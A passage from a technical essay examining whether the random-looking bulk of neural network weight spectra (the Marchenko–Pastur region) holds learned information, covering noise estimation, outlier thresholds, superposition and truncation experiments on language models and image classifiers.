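| 1 billion | 0.43 | 65% | 7.7 times |
| 6.9 billion | 0.17 | 84% | 5.9 times |

The third column assumes the learning rate stayed at its peak. Pythia's rate fell during training, so neglect would leave somewhat more than the column shows, but never more than 100%.

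In every model, the matrices grew in magnitude, although they would have shrunk without gradient updates. In the 410-million-parameter model, the starting values could account for at most about 2% of the final sum of squared entries, even if they had all survived unchanged. Ding also found little similarity between the starting and final matrices, although the distribution of the entries was still almost exactly Gaussian, as it was at the start.

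This changes how we should read the finding by Staats and colleagues that Pythia's attention-output matrices stay close to their random starting values, apart from the effect of regularization. Part of their evidence was that the spectrum in one block of the 410-million-parameter model lay entirely inside the MP edges. But they calculated the MP law from each trained matrix's own variance, so it would have fitted equally well if the whole bulk had grown eightfold. They used a version of the model trained on deduplicated text. If it behaved like the one Ding measured, training replaced almost all of this bulk, and the result still follows the MP law.

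Regularization does affect the weights later in training. In the smallest model, the scale of the attention-output matrices peaked at around step 10,000 of 143,000, then fell by 46%. In the largest model, the scale was still rising at the end.

Either gradient noise or spread-out learning could have rebuilt the bulk, and we can't distinguish them by the size of the matrix or its resemblance to the starting values.

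### Noise from gradients

Training estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples, so every update contains some random error. The physicist Freeman Dyson worked out in 1962 how the eigenvalues of a matrix move when its entries receive many small random changes. Aarts, Lucini and Park (2024), in *Stochastic weight matrix dynamics during learning and Dyson Brownian motion*, applied this to neural networks. At each step, an eigenvalue xᵢ of WᵀW, which is a squared singular value, changes as follows:

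xᵢ → xᵢ + Kᵢ + Σⱼ gᵢ² / (xᵢ − xⱼ) + √2 gᵢ ηᵢ

Here Kᵢ is the systematic push from the loss, gᵢ is the strength of the noise, and ηᵢ is a random number with variance 1 (not the learning rate). The sum over all the other eigenvalues appears because a random change to the matrix mixes the singular vectors of neighbouring components, which drives their eigenvalues apart. An eigenvalue 0.01 away repels ten times as strongly as one 0.1 away.

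The push from the loss is proportional to the learning rate, while the repulsion is proportional to the learning rate squared divided by the batch size, so the balance between them depends on the ratio of learning rate to batch size. Aarts and colleagues confirmed this on a restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple two-layer model, with ten units in each layer. They trained 7,500 copies at each setting on data whose ten target eigenvalues included four pairs of equal values. Noise pushed the eigenvalues in each pair apart, so the trained models could not reproduce the equal values. The gaps followed the Wigner surmise, and the average gap grew with the square root of the ratio of learning rate to batch size.

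In this model, the data determined where each pair of eigenvalues sat, so the spectrum was almost entirely learned, but the gaps within pairs still looked random. The Wigner surmise can therefore hold even when the spectrum's overall shape comes from the data. It can hold because randomness from initialization survived or because training added new noise.

The same kind of noise seems to affect transformers. In *Dyson Brownian motion and random matrix dynamics of weight matrices during learning*, Aarts, Hajizadeh and colleagues (2024) trained a tiny language model with about 210,000 parameters at least 50 times. The gaps in the spectra of its key matrices followed the Wigner surmise throughout training. The bulk widened, its fitted variance rising from 1/3 to nearly 1 in some layers, and a tail formed that held 15–25% of the spectrum. They suggest that noise may have further randomized the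 lower part of the spectrum. The fitted variance alone can't confirm this, because learning could also have widened the bulk.

A rough calculation shows that gradient noise could easily have produced a bulk as large as Pythia's. Adam-type optimizers, the usual choice for transformers, make each step roughly the size of the learning rate η. If every step were pure noise, an entry would move by about η√T after T steps. For the 410-million-parameter model, that is 0.0003 × √143,000 ≈ 0.11, or about 0.07 if the learning rate falls to zero along a cosine curve. The entries of its attention-output matrices ended with a standard deviation of only about 0.02, so the loss or some other influence must have kept them smaller.

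Real gradient noise is also less uniform than the simplest theory assumes. In *From SGD to Spectra*, Olsen, Fatehmanesh and colleagues (2025) derived a similar equation for singular values by assuming noise of equal strength in every direction, and used it to predict the eight largest singular values of one layer over 800 batches. The predictions were close at first but became less accurate after about batch 300, as a tail formed. The team attributes the error to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others. That would be expected, because each gradient lies along the current activations. Such noise would accumulate mainly in the directions the network uses, and could look partly structured.

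### Learned structure in many directions

The clearest evidence that a random-looking region can contain learned information comes from networks that memorised shuffled labels. When Staats and colleagues shuffled all the training labels, the leading singular vectors were somewhat closer to the Porter–Thomas distribution than those of networks trained on correct labels. The shuffled labels were random, so there was little reason for what the network learned about them to form a regular pattern.

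Small singular values can also come from training. *SLTrain* (2024) trains each weight matrix as the sum of two learned parts, one low-rank and one sparse (with most entries zero). The sum's largest singular values came mainly from the low-rank part, and its smallest from the sparse part. Other networks may not divide their learning this way, but the result shows that trained weights can contribute mostly to small components.

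In ordinary language models, the weights keep changing after the spectrum has settled. *The Stability of Singular Distribution* (2026) tracked GPT-2 and LLaMA models during training. The list of singular values soon had a cosine similarity close to 1 with its final version, while the weights approached their final values slowly. Cosine similarity makes the spectrum look more settled than it is, because any two ordered lists of positive numbers tend to score high. For example, a perfectly flat spectrum would score 0.85 against the quarter-circle spectrum of a random square matrix.

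In *Diffract*, Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo 2 language models further on mathematics, instructions or general text. The singular values hardly changed. When they put the old singular values back into the newly trained matrices, the models performed just as well, so the new abilities must have depended on changes to the singular vectors.

Those changes were largest in vectors belonging to narrow peaks in the spectra of the attention matrices. The peaks were absent after 20 billion tokens of initial training but present in models trained on 100 billion or more, and neither the MP law nor a power law fits them. In these models, at least part of the learning that does not change the singular values is concentrated in particular parts of the spectrum.

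## Where does the bulk end, and what can hide inside it?

To place the edges of the MP law, researchers must estimate the noise level σ from a spectrum that includes whatever training added.

### Estimating the noise level

The simplest estimate is the variance of all the matrix's entries, which Staats and colleagues used for transformers. Learned outliers add to that variance, so the fitted law comes out too wide. Other methods rely on the middle of the spectrum, where outliers have less influence:

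- Gaussian broadening replaces each singular value with a narrow bell curve, adds the curves into a smooth density, and finds the MP law closest to it.
- Bulk eigenvalue matching analysis (BEMA) ignores the largest and smallest fifths of the singular values. It then finds the σ at which the rest best match the values that the MP law predicts for their ranks.
- The median method compares the median singular value with the median of the MP law. Gavish and Donoho (2013), in *The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)*, give constants which imply that the median squared singular value of a square noise matrix is about 0.653σ²n.

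The table applies these rules to a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix whose noise ends at 2, with and without 100 outliers at 3.

| Rule | Estimated edge, noise only | Estimated edge, with 100 outliers |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of all entries | 2.00 | 2.68 |
| BEMA | 2.00 | 2.26 |
| Median, with the MP constant | 2.00 | 2.24 |
| Median, with the shortcut discussed below | 1.14 | 1.28 |

BEMA users usually raise the edge slightly because the largest random singular value fluctuates in a finite matrix. For this matrix, the usual adjustment moves the edge from 2 to about 2.003, a change far smaller than the errors in the right-hand column.

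*Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices* compares two ways of estimating the bulk's edge, BEMA and Gaussian broadening, on three kinds of image classifier and concludes that the choice makes no substantial difference. In 19 of the 22 layers, the two methods' outlier counts differed by five or fewer. The largest disagreement was 226 against 260 outliers, in a layer with 1,024 singular values. Even in that layer, BEMA scored 0.969 and Gaussian broadening 0.971 on a measure of how closely the outliers' singular vectors should match the underlying learned directions. Truncating every layer of a LeNet classifier gave 76.3% accuracy with either method.

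The score is a weak test of the edge, though. It calculates the match from the MP model instead of measuring it, and it gives little weight to outliers just above the edge, which are the only ones the methods classify differently.

Testing the singular vectors for randomness can locate the edge of the bulk without an estimate of σ. In the MLP1024 classifier of Staats and colleagues, this test gave nearly the same boundary as the MP fit. Many vectors inside the bulk looked slightly too random, with p-values above the average for random vectors. The learned vectors had entries whose average was clearly different from zero. All the other vectors must be at right angles to these, which pulls the average of their own entries closer to zero than chance would. When the team added ten such components to a random matrix, the average p-value of the vectors rose from 0.5 to 0.71. Learned components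 can therefore change the statistics of the bulk vectors without storing anything in the bulk.

Noise is easier to estimate in a single training update than in a finished weight matrix, because there is no second measurement of the finished matrix to compare it with. *Does Muon Need Fine-Grained Spectral Shaping?* (2026), a study of the Muon optimizer, splits each batch of training examples and uses the difference between the parts to estimate the noise in the update.

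### A median rule that counts noise as signal

Dewage and colleagues estimate the noise variance as median(s²)/(1 + γ), where γ is the longer side of the matrix divided by the shorter. This assumes that the median squared singular value lies midway between the squared edges of the MP law, at 1 + γ in units of the noise variance. In a square matrix the squared edges are 0 and 4, so the midpoint is 2, but the median is 0.653 because squared singular values cluster near zero. The rule therefore underestimates the variance here by a factor of three.

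If the study then uses the standard formula for the upper edge, it counts a singular value of a square matrix as an outlier whenever that value exceeds √2 ≈ 1.41 times the median. The correct factor is about 2.48, so the rule would flag about 31% of the singular values in a random matrix, or 1,290 in a 4,096 by 4,096 one. In the study, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, whose attention matrices are that size, average between 1,391 and 1,519 outliers per layer. Across all the study's square matrices, from BERT to Qwen2.5, between 33% and 39% of singular values are counted as outliers.

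Subtracting the 31% that the rule flags in pure noise doesn't give the number of real outliers either. In the 1,000 by 1,000 example, the rule flags 314 singular values when the matrix is pure noise and only 321 when it contains 100 real outliers, because the outliers also raise the median.

The number of outliers also depends on the shape of the matrix. Dewage and colleagues report that value matrices have far fewer outliers in models with grouped-query attention, where several query heads share one key-value head. The count falls from 1,392 in LLaMA-2-7B to 219 in LLaMA-3-8B. But the value matrices of LLaMA-3-8B are 1,024 by 4,096, and the rule flags only about 138 singular values in pure noise of that shape. The count expected from noise alone falls about ninefold between the two models, more than the sixfold drop they observed, so the drop is not evidence that grouped-query attention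 changes how value matrices store information.

Dewage and colleagues acknowledge that the formula is approximate, but they describe the difference from the true median as slight.

### When a learned component becomes visible

Even a cutoff placed exactly at the bulk's edge misses some learned components. Suppose training adds one component of strength θ, with singular vectors u and v, to a square noise matrix whose bulk of singular values ends at 2. If an input of length 1 points along v, the learned component produces an output of length θ along u. The noise adds an output of length about 1, almost at right angles to u. The total output has length about √(θ² + 1), so the largest singular value is at least about that large. For θ = 2 this lower bound is 2.24, which is above the edge. For θ = 0.9 it is only 1.35, which doesn't guarantee that the component stands out from the bulk.

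The largest singular value is usually higher than this bound, because an input tilted slightly away from v can also exploit the noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved where it ends up in the limit of large matrices. For a square matrix, an outlier appears at the value z > 2 where the average of z/(z² − s²) over the noise's singular values s equals 1/θ. That average is (z − √(z² − 4))/2. It equals 1 at the edge and falls as z grows, so the equation has a solution only when θ is greater than 1. The solution is

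z = θ + 1/θ

A component of strength 2 therefore appears at 2.5, while one of strength 0.9 produces no outlier at all.

For an m by n matrix with β = m/n and σ√n set to 1, a component must be stronger than β^(1/4) to appear above the bulk. In a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix this threshold is about 0.71, so a component of strength 0.9 appears at 1.54, just above the edge of 1.5. The same learned component can be visible in a model's key matrix but hidden in its query matrix.

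Visible components are also distorted. The table shows how much of the observed singular vector lies along the learned one, measured by the squared cosine of the angle between them. The last two columns give the total squared error in recovering the learned component if an analyst keeps or deletes the observed one.

| Learned strength | Observed singular value | Squared cosine | Error if kept | Error if deleted |
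|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | no outlier | 0 | – | 0.81 |
| 1.1 | 2.01 | 0.17 | 4.48 | 1.21 |
| 1.5 | 2.17 | 0.56 | 3.33 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 0.75 | 2.75 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5.20 | 0.96 | 2.12 | 25.00 |

Just above the edge, keeping a component causes more error in the recovered weights than deleting it, because its singular vectors are mostly noise. Keeping a component gives less error only above 4/√3 ≈ 2.31, which Gavish and Donoho proved is the best single cutoff for recovering a few learned components from uniform noise. This cutoff minimizes error in the weights, but a network's accuracy may depend on a badly distorted component that it removes.

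### Undoing the shift

Because noise inflates the outliers, Staats and colleagues shrink them back before deleting small components, a filter that improved image classifiers trained on partly wrong labels. With σ√n set to 1, the inverse formula is

θ = √((A + √(A² − 4β)) / 2), where A = s² − 1 − β

For a square matrix and s = 2.5, A is 4.25 and the inner root is 3.75. Half their sum is 4, and the square root of that is 2, the original strength.

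The formula in the preprint by Staats and colleagues seems to lack the division by 2 that Gavish and Donoho include. Without it, the result would be √8 ≈ 2.83, so a correction meant to shrink the outlier would enlarge it. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, since Staats and colleagues report that the correction changed their largest singular values only slightly.

Near the edge, the correction is large and depends heavily on σ. For an observed value of 2.3, the formula gives a learned strength of 1.72 if the edge is at 2, but about 1.4 if the median method has put the edge at 2.24, as in the example with 100 outliers.

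### What a hidden component can do

In *Enhancing Accuracy in Deep Learning Using Random Matrix Theory*, Berlyand, Sandier and colleagues (2023) remove singular values below the MP edge during training. They reason that these values probably belong to the random part of the matrix, which contains no valuable information. But a learned component below the detection threshold also sits entirely inside the bulk, which weakens the inference that values below the edge are random.

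Such a component can still have a strong effect. Suppose a later layer uses only the output of the 1,000 by 1,000 matrix along u. For an input of length 1 along v, the learned component of strength 0.9 contributes 0.9 to that output, and the noise contributes about 0.03. The component doesn't stand out in the spectrum, but its contribution here is about 28 times as large as the noise.

The hidden component does not match any single observed component. If its directions are unrelated to the noise, the largest tenth of the observed components supplies about 65% of the 0.9, and the smallest half supplies about 4%. Weaker hidden components are spread more evenly, but the smallest half never supplies more than about 11%. Deleting everything below the upper edge would destroy the hidden component, while deleting only the smallest half would barely weaken it. If deleting only the smallest components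 of a square matrix does serious damage, a few hidden components of this kind are probably not the cause. The calculation doesn't cover components whose directions depend on the starting noise, which training might produce.

The theorem also assumes that the number of learned components stays fixed as the matrix grows. If learning makes small changes in every direction, its contribution can look like a random matrix. The sum of two independent random matrices, each with its edge at 2, has its edge at 2.83 and fits the MP law just as well. The fitted σ would be larger, and no choice of edge could separate the two parts.

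### Above, inside and below the edges

A singular value above the upper edge shows that the matrix is not just noise of uniform variance. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which applies the MP edge to changes in weights, treats every such value as signal, but this follows only if the noise has the same variance everywhere. For example, tripling the entries in 100 rows of a 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix with an edge at 2 produces at least 50 singular values above 2.9, even though the matrix contains nothing learned. The edge calculated from the variance of all its entries is only 2.68. *ScreeNOT* (2020) offers a threshold for this more general kind of noise, estimated from the observed singular values without assuming an MP law.

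Inside the edges, the spectrum cannot distinguish noise from learned components that are too weak to stand out.

A simple signal-plus-noise model, in which a few learned components are added to independent noise, cannot produce an outlier below the lower edge of the bulk. For example, if a 1,024 by 4,096 noise matrix has one learned component, removing that component's input direction v leaves noise with 4,095 input dimensions, whose smallest singular value is still at about the lower edge. Restoring v cannot decrease any of the singular values. An outlier below the lower edge therefore suggests that training weakened particular directions already present in the noise, or that the noise was uneven to begin with.

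Staats and colleagues found the following pattern in the tenth block of two language models:

| Matrix | Pythia (410 million parameters) | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Outliers above | Outliers above |
| Key and value | Outliers above | Outliers above and below |
| Attention-output | None of note | None of note |
| Up-projection | Outliers above and below | Outliers above and below |
| Down-projection | Outliers above and below | None below |

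Some of the lower outliers could come from how σ was estimated. If upper outliers held 30% of the sum of squares in a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, estimating σ from all entries would raise the lower edge from 0.5 to about 0.6, and about 70 ordinary noise values would fall below it. But the singular vectors provide separate evidence of structure at the lower end. In BERT's up-projection matrix, vectors at both ends of the spectrum had overlaps above 0.5 with a main direction of the activations, while a random vector's largest overlap would be about 0.1. A small singular value in such a direction may mean that the layer has learned to damp an input that varies a lot. In Pythia, overlaps for the large singular values appeared within the first 1,000 updates, but those for the smallest ones developed only late in training.

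"The smallest 10%" is therefore a different set from "the bulk". It is defined by rank, so it can include both lower outliers and ordinary noise, and it leaves out most of the bulk. Its share of the sum of squares also depends on the matrix's shape. The smallest tenth of the components holds about 0.08% of the sum of squares in a square noise matrix and about 3.3% in a 1,024 by 4,096 noise matrix. So deleting the same percentage of components from every matrix in a model removes a far larger share of the sum of squares from the rectangular ones.

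## Can a matrix that looks random do necessary work?

*Spectral Unforgetting* treats the part of the spectrum that fits the MP law as having no function. Dewage and colleagues more cautiously use their split at the MP edge as a rough guide to signal and noise, not as proof that everything below the edge is noise. Their caution is justified because a matrix can pass every test of randomness and still do all of a network's work. It is harder to establish whether training produces such matrices.

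### Different matrices with the same spectrum

A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million entries, but its spectrum has only 1,000 singular values. The other 999,000 degrees of freedom are in its singular vectors. Multiplying a working matrix by a random rotation Q turns each term s·uvᵀ of its singular value decomposition into s·(Qu)vᵀ, which keeps the spectrum but sends the output in directions the next layer can't use.

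Rotating the next matrix to match undoes the damage. In the original transformer design, an attention score is the dot product of a query vector and a key vector. Applying the same rotation to one attention head's query and key matrices leaves every score unchanged, while rotating only one matrix scrambles the scores. The two matrices are useful partly because of how they are aligned with each other, which a randomness test on either one alone can't detect.

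Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026), in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work*, measured how much a network can learn through its singular vectors alone. They trained networks with five hidden layers of 512 units on the MNIST digits. When they kept every singular value at 1 and trained only the singular vectors, the networks reached 95.5% accuracy, compared with 97.5% when they trained everything. When they instead kept the singular vectors fixed at random and trained only the singular values, accuracy reached 37%.

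In another experiment, each layer's singular values came from a random initial matrix and stayed fixed throughout training. These networks still reached about 90% accuracy on MNIST. Even a linear classifier gets about 92%, so the result is weak evidence about harder tasks. But chance is 10%, so the networks learned to do far better than chance without any change in their spectra.

Large models also seem able to learn by rotating their singular vectors. The OLMo 2 models in Borodin and colleagues' work did this, though they had already gone through a long first round of training.

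### A memory whose spectrum follows the MP law

A Hopfield network is a simple memory made of neurons that are each either +1 or −1. To recall a pattern, every neuron repeatedly takes the sign of a weighted sum of all the neurons. The network has stored a pattern if it stays there once it arrives and returns there from nearby states. The standard weights follow Hebb's rule, which strengthens the link between two neurons each time they agree in a pattern:

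Γᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σₚ ξᵢᵖ ξⱼᵖ

Here N is the number of neurons and ξᵢᵖ is the value of neuron i in pattern p. When the patterns are random and the network is large, the non-zero eigenvalues of this matrix follow an MP law between (1 − √α)² and (1 + √α)², where α is the number of patterns divided by N (Agliari, Fachechi and Luongo, 2025, *The importance of being empty*). The network can recall its patterns up to α ≈ 0.138.

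With 100 patterns in 1,000 neurons, α is 0.1 and the memory works. The matrix has 900 eigenvalues of zero and 100 between about 0.47 and 1.73. These are also its singular values, because the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. None of them stands out, even though the matrix consists entirely of stored patterns.

We can work out how the patterns are spread over the components. If u is an eigenvector of length 1 with eigenvalue λ, then

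λ = uᵀΓu = Σₚ (u·ξᵖ)² / 1,000

Each pattern has a squared length of 1,000, so (u·ξᵖ)²/1,000 is the share of pattern p that lies along u. The eigenvalue is the sum of these shares over the 100 patterns, and the average share is λ/100. The average share that the top k eigenvectors keep is therefore their eigenvalue sum divided by 100. The MP law then gives:

| Eigenvectors kept | Average share of each pattern kept |
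|---|---|
| Top 10 | 16% |
| Top 50 | 63% |
| All 100 | 100% |

Individual patterns stay close to these averages. With the top 50 eigenvectors, most keep between 55% and 70%. Truncation therefore damages all the memories rather than erasing some and sparing others.

Keeping only the top 50 eigenvectors makes recall much less accurate. If the network starts exactly at a stored pattern and updates once, and the interference from other patterns is roughly Gaussian, the full matrix gets about one neuron in 4,000 wrong, while the top 50 eigenvectors alone get about one in 10 wrong. Correcting the scale would not help, because each neuron uses only the sign of its input. A matrix built from 100 new random patterns would have the same spectrum but none of the old memories, so every component is specific in the sense used above.

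The spectrum also can't show whether the stored patterns are the right ones. Agliari and colleagues consider a network that learns from noisy copies of the patterns, in which some values have flipped sign. If it learns from one copy of each pattern, their formula gives the same MP law whether the copies are perfect or have half their values flipped at random, which leaves no information about the originals.

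Unlike this matrix, real weight matrices come from gradient descent rather than a fixed rule, and they nearly always have full rank. Real data also contains some patterns that matter far more than others, and these should produce outliers. A more realistic version of the example would be a layer that stores many unrelated items of about equal importance.

### A student that copies random weights

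A student network that perfectly copies a random teacher network is a similar case. Thamm and colleagues acknowledge that their tests would miss everything the student learned.

Gradient descent can produce such a copy, at least in theory. Zhou, Barbier and Goldt (2026), in *Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks*, analysed a student and a teacher with one hidden layer each, the same width, and Gaussian random weights at the start. The student sees one new example at a time, labelled by the teacher. It learns in stages:

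- At first it learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the teacher's function. It recovers the teacher's weights up to a rotation, and no student neuron closely resembles any single teacher neuron.
- Later, many student neurons start to match particular teacher neurons.
- Finally, the matched neurons converge on their teacher counterparts.

A student may never reach the second stage if it sees too few examples. For a typical activation function with a cubic part, the number needed grows roughly as the cube of the network's width, so doubling the width requires nearly eight times as many. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) describes a similar threshold for a student that makes the best possible use of a fixed dataset. Such a student recovers only combinations of the teacher's weights below the threshold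 and begins to align with the weights themselves above it.

A student that completes the last stage has a weight matrix of independent Gaussian entries both before and after training, so the same MP law fits both matrices. Only comparing them directly would show that training had replaced one with the other. Replacing the trained matrix with a fresh Gaussian draw would return the student to the performance of an untrained network.

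Thamm and colleagues argue that image classification is unlike this case, because the rule that connects images to labels fits into a matrix of low rank, so training adds a few strong components to a random bulk. This is plausible for the rule, but less so for exceptions to it. Staats and colleagues trained classifiers on shuffled labels, which follow no rule, and the classifiers stored them mainly in random-looking components. Language models also have to memorise many arbitrary facts, such as dates of birth. Whether they store these facts in the bulk is an open question that the teacher–student theory can't answer.

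### Many features in overlapping directions

A feature is a property of the input, such as "this word is a surname", that a network represents as a direction in its activations. In a space of 1,000 dimensions, at most 1,000 directions can all be at right angles to one another, but far more can be close to right angles. Networks seem to use this to store more features than they have dimensions, which researchers call superposition.

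Suppose a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix handles 10,000 features. For each feature, it detects a random direction b in the input and writes to a random direction a in the output with a strength of 0.316, so the matrix is the sum of 10,000 terms of the form 0.316·abᵀ. Its entries vary as much as those of the random matrix with an edge at 2, and its spectrum is almost the same. The spectrum's upper edge is about 2.09, so roughly ten singular values would be just above 2, but none would correspond to a single feature. Each feature's strength is also well below the strength of 1 that a lone component needs to produce an outlier.

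The matrix still works when few features are active. If one feature is active, the output along its own direction a is 0.316, while interference from the other 9,999 features adds only about 0.03. The interference grows with the number of active features and is as large as the signal at about 100, so the scheme depends on most features being inactive most of the time.

Truncation would weaken every feature by a similar amount, for much the same reason as in the Hopfield network. When all the features have equal strength, truncation preserves the same fraction of the average feature as it does of the sum of squared singular values. In a square matrix with a random-looking spectrum, the smaller half of the components accounts for 11% of that sum, so deleting it would weaken the average feature by 11%. In a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix, the smaller half accounts for about 29%. Superposition could therefore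 be widespread in a square matrix without making its smallest components very important, even though deleting the whole bulk would destroy nearly everything.

Learned features are not necessarily arranged at random. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that, in small toy models, the most strongly represented features overlap less than random vectors would, especially when the features are about equally common. It compares this result to an equiangular tight frame, in which all the vectors are equally far apart. The singular values of such a frame are all equal, so its spectrum would be narrower than an MP law. Correlated features can have the opposite effect. In the toy models of *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026), weight decay and a small number of dimensions favour low-rank solutions, in which related features share directions and reinforce one another.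 These shared directions should show up as outliers in the spectrum.

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a small example of why the number of components in a matrix doesn't tell you how many features it represents. They place five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, and heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The matrix has three non-zero singular values, two of them equal, and no component belongs to rock alone. They add that two models with similar overall spectra can distribute their features very differently. To tell such models apart, they measure how much of each feature falls in each part of the spectrum, but this requires knowing the feature directions first.

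GPT-2's embedding table may be a case of superposition. It gives each of 50,257 tokens its own vector of 768 numbers, so there are 65 times as many tokens as dimensions. *How Does Attention Help?* (2026) finds about 10 to 30 outliers in the table's spectrum and describes the rest as noise. But a random-looking vector still works well as a label for a token. Two random vectors with 768 entries have a typical cosine similarity of only about 0.04, so later layers can easily tell them apart.

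The evidence that the rest is noise is also weak. The paper compares the bulk with a generalised MP law that takes the data's covariance as an input, but it estimates that covariance from the same embedding table. With 65 rows for every column, this law changes the covariance spectrum very little, so a close match was almost guaranteed. The match would be just as good if the bulk held the information that distinguishes one token from another.

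### How much of the output comes from the bulk?

The bulk can also dominate a layer's output when the outliers are much stronger than any single bulk component. Take the 1,000 by 1,000 random matrix with its edge at 2 and add five outliers with singular values of 6. The squared singular values of the bulk sum to about 1,000, and those of the outliers to 5 × 36 = 180. If inputs are isotropic, meaning that they vary equally in every direction, each component's share of the average squared output length is proportional to its squared singular value. The bulk then supplies

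1,000 / (1,000 + 180) ≈ 85%

Researchers often call squared length energy, so about 85% of the output energy comes from the bulk.

Real inputs are concentrated in some directions more than others, because neighbouring pixels have similar values and common words produce similar activations. The network's own operations add to the imbalance. For example, suppose 1,000 neurons receive independent standard Gaussian inputs and replace negative values with zero. Their outputs average about 0.4, so about 32% of their energy lies along a single direction, the one in which all the outputs increase equally.

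The overlaps that Staats and colleagues measured in transformers suggest that training also aligns the outliers with the activations. If the variance of the activations in the example were ten times as large along the five outlier directions as along the others, the bulk's share of the energy would fall from 85% to about 36%. If it were a hundred times as large, the share would fall to about 5%.

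The overlaps alone don't give the bulk's share of the energy in a real layer, because Staats and colleagues matched each singular vector with whichever eigenvector of the activations' covariance matrix it overlapped most, even if that eigenvector had little variance. A large share also wouldn't make the bulk useful if later layers didn't use the directions it writes to, which is possible.

The singular vectors of an untrained random matrix are unrelated to the data, so each component's expected share of the output energy depends only on its squared singular value, even when the inputs are far from isotropic. Information about the input is spread over all the components, and truncation is likely to remove much of it.

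### Untrained weights that the network needs

Staats and colleagues tested this in an appendix using lazy learning, in which a network's weights barely leave their starting values, unlike feature learning, in which they change substantially. To produce this, the team multiplied the inputs to the final softmax (the step that turns scores into probabilities) by 15, so that tiny weight changes had large effects. They then divided the loss by 15² to keep the updates small.

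On CIFAR-10, a feature-learning network with three hidden layers of 512 units reached 53% accuracy, and a lazy network of the same size reached 44%. Deleting the smallest 20% of the singular values in the hidden layers had a negligible effect on the feature-learning network but significantly reduced the lazy one's accuracy. The lazy network remained more fragile until about 90% of the singular values were gone, when both were close to chance accuracy. The smallest 20% of a square random matrix's singular values hold less than 1% of its energy, so the lazy network seems to have relied on fine details of its activations.

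The second experiment compared two networks with four hidden layers. One, with all its layers trained, reached 53.5% accuracy. The other, with its first two layers frozen at their random starting values, reached 46%. Staats and colleagues then deleted singular values from the first two layers of each network until the sum of those layers' singular values had fallen by 80%. The fully trained network still scored 50%, while the one with frozen layers fell to 10%, the accuracy of random guessing on this dataset.

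If the deletion starts with the smallest values, it leaves about 49 of the 512 components in a square random layer, which hold about 30% of the layer's energy. The trained network's accuracy suggests that training had concentrated what the later layers needed into the strongest components of the first two layers. This could not happen in the frozen layers, so the later layers had learned to use the whole random projection.

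The team equalised the mass they removed but did not rescale the remaining weights, so the frozen network's activations also shrank. This shrinkage probably explains little of the collapse. Apart from the effect of bias terms, layers whose only nonlinearity is replacing negative values with zero shrink their outputs in proportion to their inputs, which leaves the ranking of the classes unchanged.

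Larger networks can also benefit from untrained weights, though not reliably. Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019), in *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, studied ResNets, image classifiers built from blocks whose output is added to their input. They left most of the blocks frozen at their random starting values, trained the rest, and compared the result with a network that lacked those blocks altogether. The table gives the error rates:

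| Dataset | Network | All blocks trained | Most blocks frozen | Those blocks removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | 8.40% | 11.74% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet101 | 8.53% | 9.21% | 9.23% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet152 | 8.54% | 9.17% | 9.23% |
| ImageNet | ResNet50 | 34.74% | 44.36% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet101 | 32.78% | 36.03% | 41.50% |
| ImageNet | ResNet152 | 31.74% | 35.75% | 41.50% |

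On ImageNet, a harder dataset with 1,000 classes, the frozen blocks reduced the error of the two deeper networks by more than 5 percentage points compared with having no blocks. On CIFAR-10 they made almost no difference to these networks, which suggests the task was easy enough to solve without them. In ResNet50, the frozen blocks increased the error on both datasets.

A lazy layer can also combine necessary random weights with learned changes that are too small to detect. Thamm and colleagues trained a lazy version of MLP512 whose second hidden layer matched the random-matrix predictions. The network reached 50.4% on CIFAR-10, against 55.2% with normal training. When they restored that layer's initial weights, accuracy fell to 42.3%. The small learned change added about 8 points, even though it didn't show up in the spectrum, the gaps or the singular vectors.

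They found it by subtracting the starting matrix from the final one and analysing the difference, which contained a low-rank part. The remaining 42.3% came from a network in which this layer was untrained. The later layers can still depend on that particular random matrix. Mason-Williams and colleagues found on MNIST that restoring a middle layer's own starting weights lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, while a new random draw lowered it to chance.

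These experiments apply most directly to networks that keep much of their random initialization. Dong and colleagues showed that a transformer can also use frozen random query and key matrices, but engineers normally train every matrix in a language model. Ding found that little of the initial matrix remained after training in the Pythia attention-output matrices he measured. If the bulk of those matrices does necessary work, the reason can't be that later layers adapted to the initial random values.

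## What happens when the small components are removed?

The direct way to test whether a network needs its small components is to delete them and measure what it can still do. Results range from no loss to chance-level accuracy on one exam benchmark. Much of the difference comes from experimental design. Some teams remove the components from one layer and others from every layer, and some retrain the network before testing it.

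### Image classifiers

In 2022, Staats and colleagues deleted singular values from trained image classifiers, starting with the smallest, without retraining. They used two networks trained on CIFAR-10 (the fully connected MLP1024 and a version of MiniAlexNet) and two large ImageNet classifiers (AlexNet and VGG19). In all four, accuracy held until the deletions reached the largest singular values.

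The AlexNet result bears on Martin and Mahoney's theory of heavy-tailed self-regularization. The small components were removed from the second fully connected layer, to which Martin and Mahoney could not fit an MP law. In their theory, learned structure in such a layer extends into the small components. If so, AlexNet hardly needs that part of the structure to recognise ImageNet pictures.

Two things made the deletion more likely to be harmless, though. In the ImageNet models, the team removed small components from only one layer at a time and left the other layers intact. The fully connected layers of AlexNet and VGG19 were also trained with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training and so makes a network more tolerant of damage.

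### Memorised labels

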